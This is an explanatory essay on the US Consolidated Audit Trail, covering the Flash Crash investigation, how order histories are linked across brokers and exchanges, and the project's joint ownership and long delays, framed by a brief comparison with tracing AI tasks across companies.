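# The Consolidated Audit Trail and whether AI could have a shared record like it

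## Why regulators could not quickly reconstruct the Flash Crash

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a central US database of orders, quotes and trades in stocks and listed options. It links records from different brokers and exchanges so that a regulator can follow an order from the customer's first instruction to the final trade or cancellation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the US securities markets, proposed it on 26 May 2010, and its operators declared it complete only in July 2024. In April 2026 the SEC asked for public comments on the database's purpose and funding, as part of a comprehensive review described in *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Artificial intelligence (AI) now poses a similar tracing problem, because one task can pass through several companies' systems and each company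 keeps its own log.

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a security. A market order trades at the best price available at that moment, while a limit order sets the worst price the customer will take. The broker who receives the order chooses where to send it, and by 2010 there were many options. Exchanges display the orders they hold, "dark pools" match buyers with sellers without displaying anything, and some brokers fill orders themselves. In September 2009 exchanges handled about 73% of trading and dark pools about 8%, according to figures an SEC official gave in Markets Media's *SEC Trading and Markets Roundtable* (2012). An order can also move from one place to another. Suppose a customer wants 5,000 shares. The broker may send the order to one exchange, which fills 2,000 and passes the rest to a second exchange, which fills 1,000 more before the customer cancels what is left.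 The broker and the two exchanges then each hold part of the record of that order.

The SEC shares the work of policing the markets with self-regulatory organizations (SROs). Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, each exchange is an SRO and must enforce the law and its own rules against its members, with SEC oversight. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an SRO that supervises brokers but is not an exchange. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) combined with the part of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) that regulated member firms. An SRO has a fairly good view of its own market, but in 2010 no SRO could easily see activity in the other markets, and the SEC could not easily see activity in any of them.

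### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous about European debt that day, and share prices had drifted down. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. the decline accelerated. Stocks and futures fell by more than another 5% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The SEC's chairman, Schapiro (2010), said in *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting* that the Dow Jones index fell more than 573 points in five minutes and then regained 543 points in about 90 seconds. Laughlin et al. (2016) give a fall of about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, but that total seems to include the index's losses from earlier in the day. Most shares fell roughly in line with the market, but about 14%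 of securities fell much further, and some traded for a penny.

The two staffs published preliminary findings after twelve days, with facts and hypotheses but no explanation. Schapiro and Gensler (2010) announced the final report on 1 October, in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*. Berman (2010), one of the SEC staff who did the work, described in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* why it took so long. Suspicion fell early on a futures contract, the E-Mini S&P 500, in which a single firm had sold 75,000 contracts, worth over $4 billion according to a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*. The E-Mini trades on one market, so the CFTC gathered the relevant data in a few weeks. Its staff could then see that standing offers to buy had fallen from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 some four minutes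 later. The contract also had its own audit trail, which researchers used in *The Flash Crash* to work out how high-frequency traders had behaved.

The SEC next needed to find out whether buyers had vanished from the stock market too, and if so, whether that had happened first. This required order books from every exchange, and each exchange had its own formats, conventions and databases. A dedicated team started collecting the data in June and did not have it all in a single database until the middle of August. The team found that the stock market had followed the futures. Even then, it worked minute by minute. People who knew the data had warned that nobody could reconstruct the day to the millisecond, and even lining up a quote with a trade price proved hard. In January 2016, nearly six years after the crash, Laughlin and co-authors published what they present as the first analysis of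 the entire order book at millisecond detail.

Berman told his audience that with a consolidated audit trail, he could have given the same speech a few months sooner. It is less clear whether the CAT would have explained the crash, since the trouble began in the futures market, which the CAT does not cover.

### What the existing records held

The oldest tool was the blue sheet, a questionnaire on coloured paper that regulators posted to brokers, who filled it in by hand. An electronic version replaced it in the late 1980s. With both versions, a regulator asks a broker about a security over a given period, and the broker sends back the trades it executed, with prices, quantities and account details. Orders that never traded do not appear. In 2010 the responses also lacked the time of each trade and often the beneficial owner, the person whose money was at stake, according to the SEC's *Consolidated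 Audit Trail* (2010), the release that proposed the CAT. A 1990 Senate report had already acknowledged that the system suited narrow investigations into individual securities but not reconstructing a whole market.

Several SROs had a richer record called an audit trail, which follows each order from start to finish, even if it never trades. The main audit trails came out of settlements with the SEC. In 1996 the SEC accused the NASD of failing to investigate possible misconduct by its members, and the settlement required the NASD to build what became the Order Audit Trail System (OATS). Members reported the receipt, routing, change, cancellation and execution of each order by the end of the day. But at the time of the crash OATS covered only Nasdaq-listed shares and shares that trade over the counter. It left out orders that a market-making desk originated for its own account in the ordinary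 course of business, and the trail effectively stopped when a member sent an order to an exchange, although FINRA could link OATS records to Nasdaq's own data. A 1999 settlement with the NYSE produced a similar system for NYSE-listed shares, the Order Tracking System. It also recorded that an order had been sent to another market, but not what happened to it there.

Options had a separate audit trail, the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System (COATS). Four options exchanges had to build it together under a 2000 settlement with the SEC over weak surveillance of trade reporting, and they finished in 2005. COATS merged their trades and quotes daily in a common format. It was probably the closest thing to a cross-market record before the CAT, but it covered only options. Some stock exchanges, by contrast, required only ordinary bookkeeping from their members.

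Exchanges also supply traders with fast data feeds, but these do not name the customer behind an order. After the crash the SEC bought a system to read them, which it called MIDAS (Market Information Data Analytics System). The SEC had not had such a system before, though Berman told Markets Media in 2012 that most people had imagined it already watched the market on "a big computer with knobs and buttons". MIDAS would let staff see every quote, trade, change and cancellation in real time on the exchanges that display their orders. It gave them no access to dark pools or non-public information, so they still could not learn from it who had placed an order.

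### Why joining them took so long

These records were hard to combine, though together they seem to cover much of what an investigator would want. To connect a burst of selling at 2:45 p.m. with the person behind it, staff had to match audit trails, which gave the exact time of a trade and the clearing firm but no customer, against blue sheets, which sometimes gave the customer but not the time. Large traders made this harder by spreading their orders over several accounts at several firms, which is legal.

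Matching two sets of records reliably requires a key field, such as an order number, that appears in both. Often there was none. An exchange might give an incoming order an identifier, but no rule required the identifier to follow the order to a second exchange. Analysts then had to look for records with the same stock, the same quantity and roughly the same time, and in a busy market many trades may fit that description. Differences between clocks added to the uncertainty. In 2003 Nasdaq complained to the SEC that the data that exchanges shared through the Intermarket Surveillance Group, a voluntary body, arrived two days late, identified only the clearing firm, and relied on clocks that did not agree. Formats also differed. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), translating one format into another can introduce errors, and staff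 must return to manual work when records fail to link.

To investigate a suspected case of insider trading, regulators first consulted a daily report of cleared trades to find out which clearing firms had handled the stock. They asked those firms which brokers had executed the trades, then asked who the customers were. If the customer was an omnibus account, in which a firm pools the trades of many people, they had to ask again. The SEC said that identifying the person responsible could take days, weeks or months. Meanwhile, the number of trades in NYSE-listed stocks had risen from 2.9 million a day in January 2005 to 22.1 million in September 2009.

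### A central record and a system of requests

Regulators lacked what could be called shared evidence infrastructure. This is a standing record to which rival firms are legally required to report in a compatible form, and which investigators can search without first asking the firms. A public price feed is also shared and continuous, but it is designed for trading and doesn't identify the traders. An incident report is closer to evidence, but someone writes it after an event that already looks important, using whatever material survives.

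In a request-and-response system such as blue sheets, firms keep their own records and send extracts when a regulator asks. Its main weakness compared with a central database is that the regulator must already know whom to ask and about what. Replies also take time, and the SEC's rule on electronic blue sheets set no definite deadline. Links between one firm's records and another's may not exist, because no firm needs them for its own business.

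Some in the industry thought it was enough for regulators to request data from firms. When the SEC invited comments in 2003, a trade association for securities firms replied that its members already had to keep all the customer and transaction information regulators would want. Brut, a trading venue, warned against "costly and comprehensive technology overhauls", and the NYSE suggested linking existing audit trails. Goldman Sachs and Spear, Leeds & Kellogg saw cost as a reason for uniform reporting. They wrote that once a firm had built a reporting system, sending the same data to one more SRO would add little cost, whereas supplying different data in different formats would be expensive.

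The association's claim is not quite right. The SEC's bookkeeping rules did not require a broker to record where it had routed an order or to give the order a unique identifier, so the details needed to join records could be missing. Berman made the same point about the whole industry in 2012, saying that a hundred supercomputers would not help because the information did not exist. Collecting the old records in one place would not have been enough, because someone also had to make firms create new ones.

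In 2010 the SEC considered two more limited options: standardising and expanding the existing data sources, or letting each regulator look into the others' audit trails. It rejected both, mainly because staff would still have had to consult several stores of data and, in many cases, wait for an answer. A continuous central record removes that wait, but it has to gather everybody's orders, nearly all of them innocent, in one place. A continuous record need not be live. The SEC first wanted most reports in real time, but Rule 613, the 2012 rule that required the exchanges and FINRA to build the CAT together, accepts them by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, according to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017).

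### Was it "built after a market failure"?

The timing makes the audit trail proposal look like a response to the crash. The SEC proposed it twenty days afterwards, and InvestmentNews's *SEC proposes uniform 'audit trail'* (2010) reported the commissioners' 5–0 vote as a step towards investigating such plunges. The SEC's own press fact sheet (2010) began its background section with the events of 6 May.

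In the proposing release, however, the long sections on the background and reasons for the rule mention the crash in just two footnotes. In both, the SEC states only that a consolidated audit trail would have helped it reconstruct the day quickly. The main argument concerns the gaps between audit trails and the slowness of blue sheets, and it draws on comments the SEC collected in 2003 and after a second request in 2004. In response to the second request, the NASD wrote that no single SRO could capture all the trading in a product, or even all the trading related to a single order.

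Schapiro told the meeting on 26 May that an SEC task force had been working on the proposal since the previous summer. David Shillman, another SEC official, said in the Markets Media interview that staff had largely prepared the proposal by the time of the crash and that the timing was "coincidental". The task force's starting date and the content of the release both support his account, though an official has some reason to present his agency as ahead of events.

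The phrase is right about the order of events but mostly wrong about the cause. The crash publicly showed what the SEC could not do, and it may well have sped up the proposal, though nobody can say how long the draft would otherwise have waited. But the CAT's designers set out to repair an older failure of supervision. OATS, the NYSE's system and COATS had each come out of a case in which the SEC accused SROs of not watching their own markets properly. Each settlement dealt only with its own part of the market, and only the options exchanges had to make their records fit anyone else's.

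## How the record follows one order across brokers and exchanges

The CAT follows an order as it passes from one firm to another, the point where older audit trails stopped. Each time a broker or exchange receives, passes on, changes, cancels or executes an order, it sends the CAT a record of that step, called an order event. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that operates the database, then joins the events from different firms into the full history of one order, a process called lifecycle linkage. It does this under the CAT NMS Plan, a contract among the exchanges and FINRA that the SEC approved in 2016.

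### What firms report

The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) lists about forty kinds of event for shares alone, with further sets for options. Many of them cover corrections, supplements and quotes. The main ones are these:

| Event | Who reports it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| New order | The broker that takes the order from a customer, or originates it | The start of the order's history |
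| Order route | The firm that sends the order on | Where it went, and with what instructions |
| Order accepted | The firm that receives it from another reporting firm | The order as it arrived |
| Child order | The broker working the order | A slice that gets its own number |
| Order modified or cancelled | Each firm that holds the order | The change, and when the firm confirmed it |
| Trade | The venue where the trade took place | Price, quantity and both sides |
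| Post-trade allocation | The broker that allocates the shares | Which customer accounts received them |

The record of a new order has 47 numbered fields, twelve of which apply only to alternative trading systems, the category that includes dark pools. The most important fields are the stock symbol, the side (buy or sell), the quantity, any limit price, the time, and any special handling instructions. The broker also reports its own order number and an account code. A separate customer code lets regulators connect accounts at different brokers.

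When an order moves between firms, the sender reports the instructions it sent and the receiver reports the instructions it got. Both reports are needed to link the order's history, because only the sender knows which of its customers' orders it was passing on, and only the receiver knows what it did next. The reports can also be checked against each other. If a sender's report has no match, either the receiver left something out or one of the firms made a mistake.

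If the receiver rejects an order, however, only the sender reports the attempt and flags it as rejected. FINRA CAT still looks for a matching report from the receiver, in case the two firms disagree about whether the receiver accepted the order. Since January 2026, senders have also been allowed to leave out port-level settings, which are instructions a trader attaches to a connection so that they apply to every order sent through it. The receiver must still report them.

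The FIA Principal Traders Group, a trade association for trading firms, has urged the SEC to go further and eliminate duplicate reporting of orders and cancellations that go to exchanges. In April 2026 the SEC asked whether reporting would be materially less accurate if only one side reported. The group's case is probably strongest for exchanges, which keep much more accurate clocks than brokers do. But an exchange does not normally need the broker's internal order number, so somebody would still have to report how that number relates to the one the exchange received.

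### The daisy chain

Under the CAT, each firm uses its own order numbers instead of passing on one assigned at the start, and FINRA CAT works out which numbers belong together. The plan calls this a "daisy chain approach". It relies on keys, which are sets of fields that together identify one order or one handover.

FINRA CAT links an order's events within a firm using the order key, which consists of the firm's identifier, its own order number, the date and time it assigned that number, and the stock symbol. To link events between two brokers, it uses the route linkage key, which consists of the sender, the receiver, the date, the symbol and a routed order ID, the identifier the sender puts on its message to the receiver. For an order to an exchange, the key also includes the name of the connection the broker used. When a sender's route and a receiver's acceptance have the same key, FINRA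 CAT matches them as records of the same handover. It repeats this at every handover, then puts a single code, the CAT-Order-ID, on every event in the chain.

Rule 613 would also have allowed a single identifier for the order's whole route, since it defines the CAT-Order-ID as "a unique order identifier or series of unique order identifiers". With the daisy chain, firms don't have to carry another firm's identifier through all their systems. But the trail can break at any handover, and firms have to agree on many small matters. For example, a broker with several identifiers must settle with its counterparty which one both will report. Exchanges differ enough that the operators publish a guide to filling in the matching fields for each one. That guide, the CAT NMS Plan's *Order and Quote Routing Field Mapping Between CAT and Exchanges* (2026), had reached version 2.18 by May.

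### One order for 1,000 shares

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares of a company with the symbol XYZ. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which splits it across three exchanges. The firms, times and numbers below are invented, but the pattern of reports follows the specifications.

| Time | Reporter | Event | Own order number | Routed order ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker A | New order, buy 1,000 | A17 | |
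| 10:00:00.020 | Broker A | Routes 1,000 to Broker B | A17 | AB_0001 |
| 10:00:00.022 | Broker B | Accepts 1,000 from Broker A | B52 | AB_0001 |
| 10:00:00.030 | Broker B | Routes 400 to Exchange X | B52 | BX_1 |
| 10:00:00.030 | Broker B | Routes 350 to Exchange Y | B52 | BY_1 |
| 10:00:00.030 | Broker B | Routes 250 to Exchange Z | B52 | BZ_1 |
| 10:00:00.031 | Exchange X | Accepts 400 | X901 | BX_1 |
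| 10:00:00.031 | Exchange Y | Accepts 350 | Y333 | BY_1 |
| 10:00:00.032 | Exchange Z | Accepts 250 | Z078 | BZ_1 |
| 10:00:00.040 | Exchange X | Trade, 400 | X901 | |
| 10:00:00.045 | Exchange Y | Trade, 200 | Y333 | |
| 10:05:00.000 | Broker A | Receives customer's request to cancel; cancels route to Broker B | A17 | AB_0001 |
| 10:05:00.003 | Broker B | Receives request; cancels routes to Y and Z | B52 | BY_1, BZ_1 |
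| 10:05:00.005 | Exchange Y | Cancels 150 | Y333 | |
| 10:05:00.005 | Exchange Z | Cancels 250 | Z078 | |
| 10:05:00.008 | Broker B | Confirms cancellation of 400 | B52 | |
| 10:05:00.010 | Broker A | Confirms cancellation of 400 | A17 | |

The number A17 links Broker A's own records. Broker A's route and Broker B's acceptance both contain AB_0001, along with the same sender, receiver, date and symbol, so FINRA CAT connects A17 to B52. It then connects B52 to the three exchanges in the same way. The linked events form a tree with one trunk and three branches, and they all get the same CAT-Order-ID. An investigator can start from the trade on Exchange X and work back to the customer's account, or start from the account and find that the customer bought 600 shares and cancelled the other 400. The exchanges report the trades, so neither broker has to.

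### A changed identifier

Suppose that Broker B reports the routed order ID as AB001 instead of AB_0001. The cause is probably software rather than a typing error. Some exchanges' message systems, for example, remove certain characters or spaces. The CAT NMS Plan's *For orders received electronically from another CAT Reporter*, which uses the same two identifiers, warns that any change to the format breaks the trail and leaves the route "Unlinked".

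The investigator then finds two histories instead of one. In the first, a customer of Broker A orders 1,000 shares, Broker A sends the order to Broker B, and five minutes later Broker A cancels 400 shares. The remaining 600 suggest that somebody bought shares for this customer, but this history contains no trades. In the second, Broker B accepts the order for 1,000 shares from Broker A and all the trades follow, but there is no customer account, so the investigator can trace the trades back only to Broker A's name.

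A person could probably match the two records by hand, as analysts did before the CAT, because the stock and quantity are the same and the times are two milliseconds apart. The advantage of the CAT is that the break is visible, and FINRA CAT reports it to the firms, which have to repair it.

If a firm uses the same route key twice, FINRA CAT does not link any of the records that share it, which is inconvenient but avoids false links. Swapped identifiers are harder to spot. Suppose Broker A sends Broker B two orders in XYZ on the same day, and Broker B swaps their identifiers. Each key is still unique and still has a matching record. Quantity is not part of the key, so FINRA CAT could link the trades to the wrong customer even if the orders differ in size.

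The rules also permit some gaps. An order sent to a foreign broker outside the system has no matching receipt report, and an order that arrives from such a broker starts a new history. A more common difficulty is that a broker may fill a customer's order by creating a separate order in its own account, sometimes for several customers at once. The SEC calls this a "representative" order, and the plan requires firms to link it to the customer orders behind it. Firms have been temporarily exempt from reporting some of these links for years. The SEC's *Order Extending Temporary Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2026) extended the exemption again in January, and the specifications now list its end date as 31 January 2028.

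### A slow clock

If the identifier is correct but Broker B's clock runs 40 milliseconds slow, Broker B records that it accepted the order at 9:59:59.982. This is 38 milliseconds before Broker A sent it and 18 milliseconds before the customer placed it.

A slow clock does not normally break the chain, because FINRA CAT matches handovers using the date but not the time of day. In principle, a link could still break if an order changed hands around midnight.

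Broker B's slow clock can mislead an investigator about who knew what, and when. Suppose a third firm, Broker C, bought XYZ at 10:00:00.005, and the investigator wonders whether somebody at Broker B had tipped it off about the customer's order. The order reached Broker B 17 milliseconds after Broker C's purchase. But because the clock was slow, Broker B's records show the order arriving 23 milliseconds before the purchase, which makes an innocent trade look suspicious.

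Lifecycle linkage also helps the investigator find clock errors. A firm cannot accept an order before anyone has sent it, so one of the two brokers' clocks must be wrong. All three exchanges recorded receiving Broker B's orders about 41 milliseconds after Broker B recorded sending them. A delay of that size on three separate connections would be an odd coincidence, so a slow clock at Broker B is the better explanation. Broker B's times would look normal without the other firms' records.

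A broker's clock can be 40 milliseconds slow without breaking the rules, because the plan requires brokers to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time. Two brokers' clocks could therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds while both complied. In the example, the whole journey from the customer's order to the last trade takes 45 milliseconds. For brokers' clocks used only for manual events, such as telephone orders, the limit is one second. Exchanges must stay within 100 microseconds, which is 500 times stricter than the 50-millisecond limit for brokers. The SEC's November 2026 proposal would keep the 50-millisecond and one-second limits, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years.

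A timestamp can be more precise than its clock is accurate. Brokers must report electronic events to the millisecond, and the CAT accepts times down to the nanosecond, but a nanosecond timestamp may still come from a clock that is 40 milliseconds off.

### Deadlines and late records

Suppose the order in the example was placed on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Under the timetable the SEC set that April, the brokers and exchanges had to report by 8 a.m. on Wednesday, and FINRA CAT had to tell them about errors by noon. Regulators could see raw, unlinked records by 8 a.m. on Thursday. Firms had until 8 a.m. on Friday to send corrections. FINRA CAT had to provide the corrected and linked history by 8 a.m. on Wednesday 17 June, six trading days after the order. For brokers, the CAT's trading day runs from 4:15 p.m. to 4:15 p.m., so an order placed at 4:20 p.m. on Tuesday would have counted as Wednesday's.

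Regulators used to get a linked version much sooner. The plan originally required FINRA CAT to connect each order's events by noon on the day after the trade, using an interim CAT-Order-ID, and to supply the final ID on the fifth day. In November 2023 the SEC moved the interim deadline to 9 p.m. On 30 September 2025, the SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2025) ended the routine interim version to save money. FINRA CAT now creates interim links only when a regulator requests them for particular dates. If the request arrives before 4 a.m. on the second day after the trade, the links should generally be ready by 9 p.m. that day. Later requests take about 14 hours. The final deadline stayed at the fifth day until a 2026 amendment moved it to the sixth. Under a change the SEC approved in December 2024, quotes from options market makers, the dealers who continually offer to buy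 and sell options, get no lifecycle links.

The September 2025 order also changed how FINRA CAT handles records that arrive too late for the ordinary process, such as a correction to AB001 that takes Broker B three weeks. Under the 2023 conditions, FINRA CAT had to process late records weekly for trades from the previous eighteen months and at least quarterly for older trades. It had to attach each record to the histories it belonged to and rebuild the affected data to look much as if the record had arrived on time. Now it has to attach late records at least quarterly, and only for trades from the past three years. It does the full rebuild only if a regulator asks for it.

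The two halves of the example could therefore stay unlinked for up to three months after Broker B has fixed its mistake. Even after they are linked, the history may have more than one CAT-Order-ID, and an investigator has to check a separate map to see which IDs go together. The SEC accepted that this would take some manual work and considered the trade-off reasonable because few late records affect the links between events.

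### How accurate the record is

Rule 613 defines the error rate as the percentage of events for which the reported data do not fully and accurately reflect what happened in the market. The plan set an initial maximum of 5%. FINRA used a related test to decide when it could retire OATS, its own older audit trail. Over at least 180 days, errors had to average no more than 5% when firms first submitted their data and no more than 2% after correction. FINRA retired OATS in September 2021, after concluding that the CAT met its standards. In April 2026, the SEC was still asking whether the CAT should have to meet a specified error rate and how to calculate it.

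The SEC gave more recent but less direct figures in its September 2025 order. It wrote that the "vast majority" of order histories were complete on time and that less than 1% of late-reported data needed extra processing to build an order's history. This is encouraging, but the percentage covers only late data, and it concerns whether records could be linked, not whether firms reported accurately.

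FINRA's 2026 findings on brokers' compliance describe the kinds of reporting failures but not their frequency. Some firms failed to report new orders, routes or executions on time, and some missed the deadline for repairing errors (Friday in the example). Others did not correct inaccurate data for which the CAT had sent them no error message. Such errors are the hardest to count because software can find an empty field or an unmatched identifier but may miss a quantity that is plausible but wrong. FINRA advises firms to compare a varied sample of their CAT reports with their own order and trade records, and to check the CAT's feedback every day even when the error rate is low.

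Even when the error rate per record is low, the rate for whole orders can be much higher. The example has four handovers between firms. If 1% of handovers failed to match, independently of one another, then 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, of such orders would have at least one break. Failures are unlikely to be independent in practice, because a fault in one broker's software can affect thousands of orders at once. An investigator looking into that broker would then find far more breaks than the average rate.

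### Why the record arrives the next day

In 2010 the SEC proposed real-time reporting. Firms objected that it would be expensive and produce more errors, and that regulators did not need the data so quickly. By 2012 the SEC largely agreed. With a next-day deadline, firms could adapt the systems they already used to send batches of data to OATS, and they had the night to check their reports. The SEC thought next-day data would serve most of its purposes, such as investigations and reconstructions of market events.

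Real-time reporting would also have been less useful than it seems, because FINRA CAT cannot link a handover until both firms have reported it, and cannot fix a broken link until one of them has sent a correction. Regulators would have received fragments in real time and the complete order histories later.

The Flash Crash, which happened on Thursday 6 May 2010, illustrates the effect of the timetable. Under the present deadlines, regulators would have had raw records of that afternoon's stock orders by 8 a.m. on Monday 10 May. If they had asked promptly for interim links, they could have expected them by 9 p.m. that day, and the final version by Friday 14 May. The SEC's team in fact waited until August. Under the deadline that applied before September 2025, interim links would have been due by 9 p.m. on Friday 7 May, without a request. The SEC described its new arrangement as "slightly slower"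 for a major market event. In this case, the interim links would have come one trading day later, which was three calendar days because of the weekend.

The same order allowed FINRA CAT to close several of its online search tools, leaving regulators with tools that require some programming. The SEC expected little harm from this, since its staff already had those skills and had built replacements for the tools they needed.

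The record would not have helped on the afternoon of the crash. Officials deciding whether to halt trading would still have had to rely on live market data, such as the feeds that MIDAS reads, and to telephone brokers to find out who was selling a particular stock at 2:50 p.m.

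## Joint ownership by the exchanges and fourteen years of delay

SEC Rule 613 required the exchanges and FINRA to design the CAT, hire a contractor and run it together, although most of them compete for the same trades. The Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC order SROs to act jointly through a national market system (NMS) plan, such as the CAT NMS Plan. Exchanges already ran the public price feeds this way.

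The choice had practical advantages. SROs write rules that bind their members, so they could require brokers to report. They had also built the older audit trails, and a system they paid for would not depend on the SEC's budget, which Congress sets each year. But COATS, the nearest precedent, had taken four options exchanges about five years, while the NASD, working alone, began collecting OATS reports less than three years after its 1996 settlement.

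### One vote per exchange

The SROs own the CAT through a Delaware company, Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC, which they created in 2019 to replace an earlier one. An operating committee runs the company, and each SRO has one vote on it. Most decisions need a majority and some important ones need two-thirds. An advisory committee represents brokers, investors and others. Its members can attend meetings and give their views before the operating committee decides, but cannot vote. The SEC has no vote either, as Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) points out, though it can reject the SROs' changes to the plan or impose changes of its own.

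FINRA has complained that four exchange groups hold 21 of the 27 votes. The list of SROs in the concept release that the SEC published in April 2026 bears out the count. Each licensed exchange has a vote, and one company may own several exchanges. The concentration is fairly new, as a comparison with the SROs that filed the plan in April 2016 makes clear:

| Owner | SROs in April 2016 | SROs in April 2026 |
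|---|---|---|
| Cboe | 2 | 6 |
| Nasdaq | 3 | 6 |
| New York Stock Exchange | 3 | 5 |
| MIAX | 1 | 4 |
| FINRA | 1 | 1 |
| Others | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 27 |

The three largest groups grew mainly by buying other exchanges, as Cboe did when it bought the four Bats exchanges in 2017, while MIAX opened new ones. With 27 votes, a majority is 14 and two-thirds is 18. Cboe, Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange together have 17 votes, enough for an ordinary decision but one short of two-thirds. With MIAX's four, they have 21. FINRA supervises brokers across the whole market and its subsidiary operates the database, yet it has one vote, the same as an exchange that opened last year. FINRA and the independent exchanges cannot pass anything without votes from these four groups. The groups are rivals and need not vote alike, however, so the totals do not prove that they control the committee. By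 November 2026 the number of SROs had risen to 29, according to Legis1.

Brokers have no vote on the committee's decisions but have to reprogram their systems to comply with them. SIFMA (2017), the trade association for large securities firms, objected that the arrangement did not give the industry "a meaningful voice". The SEC decided what the record had to contain, the SROs decided how to build it, and the brokers had to supply much of the data. Because responsibility was split this way, each could blame another when the project ran late in 2017.

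### From the proposal to a finished system

Most of the dates below come from the timeline on the SEC's page about Rule 613.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2010 | SEC proposes the rule |
| 18 July 2012 | SEC adopts Rule 613 |
| 30 September 2014 | SROs file a plan |
| 27 February 2015 | SROs replace the whole plan with a new version |
| 27 April 2016 | SEC votes to publish the new version for comment |
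| 15 November 2016 | SEC approves the plan |
| 17 January 2017 | SROs choose Thesys Technologies as plan processor |
| 15 November 2017 | SROs miss the date to start their own reporting |
| November 2018 | SROs start reporting |
| 26 February 2019 | SROs choose FINRA to replace Thesys |
| June 2020 | Large brokers start reporting |
| 1 September 2021 | FINRA retires OATS |
| 15 July 2024 | SROs declare the CAT fully implemented |

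Nearly seven of the fourteen years passed before the project had a contractor. The SEC took almost 26 months to turn its proposal into a rule, during which it dropped real-time reporting. The SROs then had 270 days to file a plan. With extensions from the SEC, they took 26 months, and five months later they replaced that plan with another. The SEC took fourteen months to publish the second version and more than six months after that to approve it. Both sides kept working in the meantime. In March 2016, for example, the SEC exempted the SROs from several provisions of Rule 613 so that the plan could depart from them.

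Rule 613 gave the SROs two months after approval to pick a plan processor, the contractor that builds and operates the database. They had been gathering bids since 2013, and FINRA was among the bidders. They chose Thesys, an offshoot of the firm that had supplied the SEC's MIDAS system. The exchanges and FINRA had to start sending data on 15 November 2017, which left Thesys ten months to write the specifications, build the database and test it. Large brokers were to follow by November 2018 and small ones by November 2019.

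On 13 November 2017, two days before the deadline, the SROs asked the SEC for a one-year delay. Their letter cited technical problems and concerns about cybersecurity, according to WatersTechnology's *Industry Tight-Lipped on CAT Status as Deadline Hits*. Mondaq's *SEC Chair Jay Clayton Rejects Request by Exchanges to Delay CAT Reporting* reports that they also mentioned the recent theft of personal data from Equifax, a credit bureau, which they said had raised hard questions about security controls. Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, refused late the next day. He said he could not back a delay on the terms the SROs had proposed, according to Financial Planning's *SEC rejects push to delay Consolidated Audit Trail*. *The CAT is Peeking Out of the Bag*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, reports that he also called the request evidence that the SROs could not meet the deadline, and told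 them to do their duty as promptly as was practical.

Some people in the market did not believe the security argument. In Markets Media's *Wall Street Resigned to a CAT Delay* (2017), Joe Saluzzi, a partner in a brokerage firm, said the industry seemed to have used the breaches "as an excuse to promote a delay". His suspicion had some basis, since the phase due to start that November covered only the exchanges' and FINRA's own data, which generally do not identify customers. But the security concern was real, because the SROs had to approve the design of a system that would later hold customers' details. Security was also not the only obstacle, as the system was not ready.

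In August 2018 Redfearn, who ran the SEC's trading and markets division, said the SROs still had not begun reporting. They had filed a new master plan in May at the request of SEC staff and now expected to start on 15 November 2018, according to Davis Polk's *CAT Nap Continues*. Clayton had refused to grant that same date. The SROs began reporting that November, but within about three months they had dropped Thesys. They chose FINRA to replace it, 25 months after choosing Thesys, and FINRA set up FINRA CAT to do the work.

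### Money and the pandemic

On 9 September 2019, Clayton issued another statement on the CAT's status, and the SEC proposed to make the SROs' cost recovery depend on meeting deadlines. The SEC evidently thought the SROs lacked a financial reason to finish. It adopted the change on 15 May 2020. The SROs now had to publish a detailed implementation plan and quarterly progress reports, and to meet four milestones: the first broker reports, complete basic reporting for shares, a working database for regulators, and full implementation by 30 December 2022. If they missed a milestone, they could recover less of their costs from brokers, and the amount shrank as the delay grew.

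The effect of the milestones is hard to judge. Large brokers started reporting five weeks after the SEC adopted the milestones, but FINRA CAT must have done most of the work for that earlier. The SROs declared the system complete more than eighteen months after the last target date, and the SEC granted several temporary exemptions before then. The threat of losing fees was also weaker than it looked, because for most of this period the SROs were not yet collecting them. They had no workable way of charging brokers until September 2023, when the SEC approved a new funding model, which a court rejected in 2025.

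The pandemic caused a separate, shorter delay of two or three months. Large brokers were due to start reporting on 20 April 2020, though the original plan had them starting in November 2018. In March, SEC staff let them wait until May, and on 20 April the SEC, citing the effects of COVID-19, moved the date to 22 June for shares and to July for simpler options orders. The same order spread broker reporting over five phases, with more complicated orders and customer information coming later.

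Regulators waited somewhat less than fourteen years for a usable record. FINRA was satisfied enough with the CAT to retire OATS in September 2021, a little over eleven years after the proposal. The remaining work was mostly on requirements that the SROs had not yet met in full, and the SEC later relaxed a few of those.

### How much of the delay joint ownership explains

The argument that joint ownership caused the delay runs roughly as follows:

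1. The exchanges had little to gain from finishing the CAT.
2. A committee of competitors makes decisions slowly.
3. Nobody outside the committee could make it hurry.
4. A single owner would therefore have finished much sooner.

The claim about incentives is plausible. An exchange earns money from trading, and a better surveillance database brings it few customers. The CAT can also expose weaknesses in an exchange's own supervision, and such weaknesses led to the older audit trails. The SEC acted on this view when it introduced the milestones. But the claim does not fit FINRA, an owner that had built OATS, had bid to build the CAT, and had to keep OATS running as long as the CAT was late.

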